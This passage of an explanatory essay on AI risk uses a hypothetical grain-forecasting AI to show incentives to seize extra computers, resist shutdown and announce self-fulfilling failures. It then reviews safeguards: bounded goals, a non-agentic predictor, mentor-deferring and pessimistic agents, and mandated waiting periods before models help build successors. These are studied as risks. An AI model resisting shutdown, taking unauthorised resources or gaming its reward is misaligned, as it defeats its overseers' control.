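The comparison works well as an illustration. It shows how a stronger party can ruin a weaker one without malice, and why physical strength or having been here first would not protect people. It also corrects the idea that an AI would have to resemble a film villain to be dangerous. Carlsmith likes the species argument for this reason and uses it when he has only two sentences to explain the risk, though he calls it "very far from airtight".

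Human dominance is much weaker as evidence. People are the only species that has come to dominate the planet in this way, and they differ from gorillas in intelligence, culture, cooperation, hands and appetites all at once. Minai (2025), in *Position Paper*, argues that expectations about the safety of general AI should draw much more on animals and people, because theirs is the only general intelligence that exists. That is a good reason to study the human case closely, but we can't tell from a single case which of these traits are necessary for dominance. The case does rule out the belief that greater mental ability can never give one kind of being control over another. It also gives some support to Ngo's fourth step, that very capable agents with conflicting goals could take control.

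The comparison is of little use as a forecast. It contains no dates or probabilities, and animals that live alongside people have variously gone extinct, declined, been rescued, been kept in captivity and thrived as pests. To guess which outcome most resembles people's own prospects, one would need to know what goals the AI systems had, whether they still depended on people, and how much their designers could correct before the systems became too powerful to correct. Gorillas didn't design humans, so their history offers no evidence on the last question.

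## Can a system be built to learn without these pressures?

Because people design AI systems, they can choose what goal a system pursues, whether it acts on its own, how it explores, and when it may help build its successor. Researchers have proposed limits on all four.

### Goals that can be fully met

If a goal has a ceiling, more information eventually stops helping, which blocks the first step of the argument. Suppose the ministry now asks its grain forecaster for an accuracy of at least 90 by 1 June, instead of the highest possible accuracy. The forecaster's utility is 1 if it meets this target and 0 if it doesn't. Two servers get it to 90. A third would raise its accuracy to about 93 but add nothing to its utility.

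The deadline also makes self-improvement less attractive. Say the forecaster could spend 20 days rewriting its software and then work twice as fast. With 30 days left, it would get 10 days at double speed, which is 20 days' worth of work, so it does better to leave the software alone. In general, a rewrite that takes *d* days and multiplies speed by *m* pays off only if

*m* × (D − *d*) > D,

where D is the number of days left. Here D would have to be more than 40. A deadline is much weaker protection against quick improvements. If the rewrite takes an hour, 30 days is plenty of time to benefit from it.

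A short horizon also has a drawback, because a forecaster whose goal ends in June has less to lose by breaking a rule.

Charging a system for information and computing blocks the fourth step, the pull toward more resources. The research agents in AIDE² had a fixed budget and learned to use it better. But a charge restrains a system only if it covers everything the system might use. If the forecaster runs its tests on a grain exporter's idle computers, the ministry's bill doesn't rise, so the charge doesn't discourage the forecaster from using them.

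The main problem with a target is that the forecaster can't be sure it has met it. Even if it is 95% sure, another check could raise its chance of success, so a forecaster that maximises that chance will keep checking until June unless checks are penalised.

The forecaster also has a reason to resist being switched off. If there is a 10% chance that an official will shut it down before June, removing that risk is worth 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095, about twice as much as complete certainty about the forecast. A small penalty per check would end the checking, but it wouldn't stop the forecaster from trying to prevent a shutdown. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes an extreme case in which an AI that wanted to be more certain that people couldn't shut it off might first end its dependence on them and then make sure they could never disable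 it.

Designers could instead tell the forecaster to accept the first plan it finds with at least a 95% chance of success. Once it found one, it would have no reason to keep searching. But it would treat all such plans alike, whether they involve renting two servers or taking over a thousand, and it might accept a plan to build another system that maximises accuracy. Making it consider the plans with the smallest drawbacks first would help, provided that the designers have assessed those drawbacks correctly.

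An agent stops learning once its goal is fully satisfied. Cohen and colleagues point out that an agent could stop exploring if its designers gave it near-perfect rewards forever and it could recognise this. This would effectively freeze its behaviour, so it would also stop getting better at its job. Many customers want software that keeps improving. An investment fund, for example, would want its software to keep seeking higher profits however much it had already made.

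### A system that predicts but does not act

All six steps assume an agent with a goal. Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would be intelligent but have no goals. It would explain what people observe and estimate the probability of any answer to any question. They say that a system's degree of agency depends on its intelligence, how strongly it pursues goals, and its *affordances*, the range of actions open to it. A person with complete paralysis, for example, may be highly intelligent but have no affordances.

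The single best solution to its training would be the correct probabilities given the data. More computing power would bring the system closer to that solution, so Bengio and colleagues expect it to become safer as it grows, whereas an agent becomes more dangerous. Their guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite computing power. More data would reduce the system's uncertainty, but a system that only reports probabilities gains nothing by seeking it out.

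Bengio's nonprofit, LawZero, is developing the idea of a Scientist AI. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* argues that training assistants to please people also trains them to care about the consequences of their own answers, which can give them goals nobody intended. The Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, is never trained this way.

Suppose a ministry forecasts the harvest. When it announces a normal harvest, the harvest is normal 70% of the time. When it announces a failure, banks refuse credit to farmers and the harvest fails 90% of the time. A forecaster that is rewarded whenever its announcement comes true will do best by announcing a failure. A predictor trained only on past records, with no reward for what follows its answers, has no such incentive.

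In July 2026, Bengio's team published *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), a formal safety case that LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) presents as a new mathematical framework. The paper argues separately that the Predictor would be accurate and that it would be safe. The safety argument relies on a property called consequence-invariance and leads to a mathematical bound. The result is theoretical and depends on assumptions about training and about how the Predictor handles unfamiliar questions.

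People could easily turn such a system into an agent, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. For example, an official could ask every morning which action would most improve the forecast, carry it out, and report what happened. Together, the official and the predictor would then pursue accuracy as the original forecaster did, including by acquiring servers. Bengio and colleagues propose using the Scientist AI to check proposed actions for danger, keeping the system under tight security, and passing laws on its use. These protections depend on the people who run the system, so they work better against accidents than against an owner who wants an agent.

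A predictor might also learn to behave like an agent from its data, since human writing is full of people pursuing goals. Gwern Branwen considered this danger mostly theoretical until GPT-3, a language model trained only to predict text, turned out to be good at imitating an agent. LawZero's Predictor is meant to avoid this by modeling the world as it is, instead of continuing a text as its author would. Whether training can reliably separate these two skills is still an open question.

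### Would people settle for a predictor?

Branwen's main objection, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, is that passive systems will lose to agents because agents are more useful and learn better.

The argument about usefulness starts with what customers want. Drivers want to be at their destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Human involvement also slows work down, which is a severe handicap in fields such as high-speed trading. In chess contests between teams that each combined people and computers, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided the games.

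An agent can learn from fewer examples than a passive system because it can choose its own data. Suppose a forecaster wants to know how much April rain a new wheat variety needs, to the nearest millimetre, and the answer lies somewhere between 0 and 100. A passive system has to wait for rain to fall on farmers' fields and needs roughly 100 records. A system that controls the water on test plots can start at 50 millimetres, then try 25 if the wheat survives or 75 if it doesn't. Each trial halves the range, so seven are enough. For an answer to the nearest tenth of a millimetre, the passive system needs about 1,000 records and the active one needs ten trials. In general, for an error of ε, choosing the data can reduce the number of examples from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

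Branwen also offers a short proof that agents can't do worse than passive systems, since an agent can always choose to only answer questions. This is the reasoning behind Good's theorem, and it has similar limits. The agent has to learn when acting is unhelpful, and it needs enough time left to benefit from what it learns by exploring.

Much of this advantage doesn't require autonomy. The ministry could use a predictor to identify the most informative trial and have its own staff open the valves. Wheat takes months to grow, so waiting a day for approval before each trial would hardly matter. The case for agents is much stronger in fast work such as computer security or trading, where the same wait could remove most of the benefit.

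Recent evidence on learning is mixed. Language models acquired most of their broad knowledge by passively predicting text, which suggests that a system can learn a lot without acting. AlphaGo supports Branwen's view, because it reached professional level by predicting human moves but became superhuman by playing against itself. *NewtonBench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested whether AI agents could discover scientific laws through experiments. Giving more capable models a tool for running code sometimes made their results worse, because they stopped exploring too early and settled for a poor solution. So more ways to act don't always make today's models better learners, although training may be able to fix this.

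The commercial evidence favours Branwen more clearly. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that AI companies build agents because users want them and investors are excited about them. Microsoft, Google and xAI all promoted agents in 2025. Drexler's argument that specialised tools would win in the marketplace looks less persuasive now than when he made it.

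Bengio and colleagues agree that competition favours agents, and conclude that only global coordination can change this. They hope coordination would be easier if there were a safe way to get many of the same benefits. A Scientist AI would therefore have to be good enough for governments and companies to accept restrictions on agents, even if agents still outperformed it at some tasks.

### Learning from a mentor

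Cohen, Catt and Hutter proved that unrestricted exploration eventually destroys or incapacitates an agent. They also designed an agent called Mentee that leaves exploration to a mentor, who could be a person or another AI system that people already trust. Mentee's drive to learn therefore doesn't lead it to try everything.

Suppose the forecaster doesn't know whether a request to the ministry's payment system would return useful data or crash it. Mentee works as follows.

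1. It keeps a set of hypotheses about how the world works and another about how the mentor chooses actions.
2. It estimates how much it would learn about both by letting the mentor act for a while.
3. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. An experienced official then decides whether to send the request, and Mentee updates its hypotheses.
4. Otherwise, it chooses the action with the highest expected reward according to its current beliefs.

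The guarantee has two parts. As time goes on, with probability 1,

max(0, V(mentor) − V(Mentee)) → 0 and β → 0,

where V is the value of each one's policy from that point on and β is the probability that Mentee defers. So Mentee ends up doing at least as well as its mentor and stops asking for help.

Mentee stops deferring because there is only so much to learn. In a simplified version, suppose Mentee starts with 2 bits of uncertainty and defers only when it expects to gain at least 0.01 bits. It can expect to defer at most 2/0.01 = 200 times.

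The proof assumes that a computer program could generate the world, that the mentor's actual policy is among Mentee's hypotheses, and that Mentee's initial uncertainty is finite. Mentee must also give almost no weight to the future beyond a bounded horizon. For example, if each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, everything after the next 44 steps makes up less than 1% of the total weight. Finally, the mentor must be someone who won't cause the disaster people fear. In a simple test world with permanent traps and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and earlier agents that try everything.

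Cohen and colleagues prefer letting the mentor veto dangerous actions when the mentor can recognise every danger, because a veto interferes less with an agent that is otherwise doing well. But some harmful plans may be so complicated that a person would never carry them out, yet wouldn't see the danger when asked to approve them.

Mentee's guarantee covers only its reward, and an agent can earn a high reward while acting unsafely. When Mentee isn't deferring to its mentor, it maximises expected reward and may do things the mentor never would. If it becomes confident that more servers would raise its reward, the guarantee doesn't stop it from taking them. A mentor makes learning less dangerous but doesn't remove the other instrumental goals.

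Cohen and Hutter therefore also studied a *pessimistic* agent, which judges each action by the worst result that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis predicts. Suppose the forecaster's accuracy is 85, and connecting to a new data source has a 90% chance of raising it to 95 and a 10% chance of damaging the forecaster's records and cutting it to 20. The expected accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 20 = 87.5, which is higher than 85, so an ordinary agent connects to the source. The pessimistic agent does not connect, because it compares the worst result, 20, with the current 85.

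Given an assumption about the hypotheses an agent considers, its designers can make it pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they choose, it will never cause an unprecedented event. Such events include disasters nobody thought to forbid, but also new discoveries. An agent that took every conceivable danger seriously would do nothing new. Cohen and Hutter's answer is again a mentor, who can set a precedent by trying something new. The agent can then improve on what people do, but it still needs them to try anything unfamiliar first.

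### Approval points and waiting periods

Even a perfectly designed predictor or Mentee wouldn't stop developers from using other systems to build more capable successors. Limits on developers are meant to address the fifth step, in which each improvement speeds up the next. The ministry could, for instance, let the forecaster propose changes to itself but adopt them only at quarterly reviews.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) describes one detailed version for AI companies. A developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a model's exact weights. The developer could then use that version only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. The period might start at 10 days and rise to 90, because some problems, such as those involving long tasks or large groups of agents, take longer to appear. The developer could keep training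 the model in the meantime. In an emergency, the auditor could release one version early for a specific purpose.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that capabilities should advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, outlined five principles for a law, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Under this proposal, a leading model with "significantly greater capabilities" could not help improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

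Anthropic is adopting a much shorter version. It will wait 14 days and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI*, adds that a new model may be used for safety and security work during the 14 days, and that Amodei describes these steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

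A wait slows research by less than its full length, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the wait lasts L days and each generation takes longer than that to build, the delay per generation is

L × (1 − research speed with the old model / research speed with the new one).

If the new model would double the speed of research, a 90-day wait delays the next generation by 45 days. If it would speed research up by only 10%, the delay is about 8 days. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) and *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimate how these delays add up over several generations.

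| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | – | – | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | – |

The estimates agree partly because they all use models from the AI Futures Project. Lifland stresses that his are very uncertain, and he generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. By comparison, he expects the six-week training delay to postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

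A wait has more effect as progress speeds up. Once ability doubles in a matter of weeks, researchers who have to wait 90 days are always working with a much weaker model than the newest one. But progress could still accelerate unless the agency kept lengthening the wait.

Developers might also avoid the wait by improving their models in small steps. Ten improvements of 7% nearly double a model's ability, though none may look significant on its own. The November 11 proposal prevents this by comparing each version with the last one that completed its wait. But a fingerprint of the weights doesn't cover changes to the surrounding code, and the Darwin Gödel Machine improved by changing only that code. An effective approval point would also have to cover a system's code, memory and tools.

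Critics disagree about how much any of this would help. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained in mid-November that nobody knew what "pacing" AI would mean in practice. A wait of a stated length partly answers that complaint. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down isn't enough and the driver has to stop. If, as he supposes, six more generations lead to dangerous capabilities, a 14-day wait for each adds up to at most 84 days.

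Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He argues even a short wait keeps a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Lifland supports the wait but wants a longer one. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, and because that is far longer than the United States' lead over China, it will probably also take an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time to negotiate one. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.
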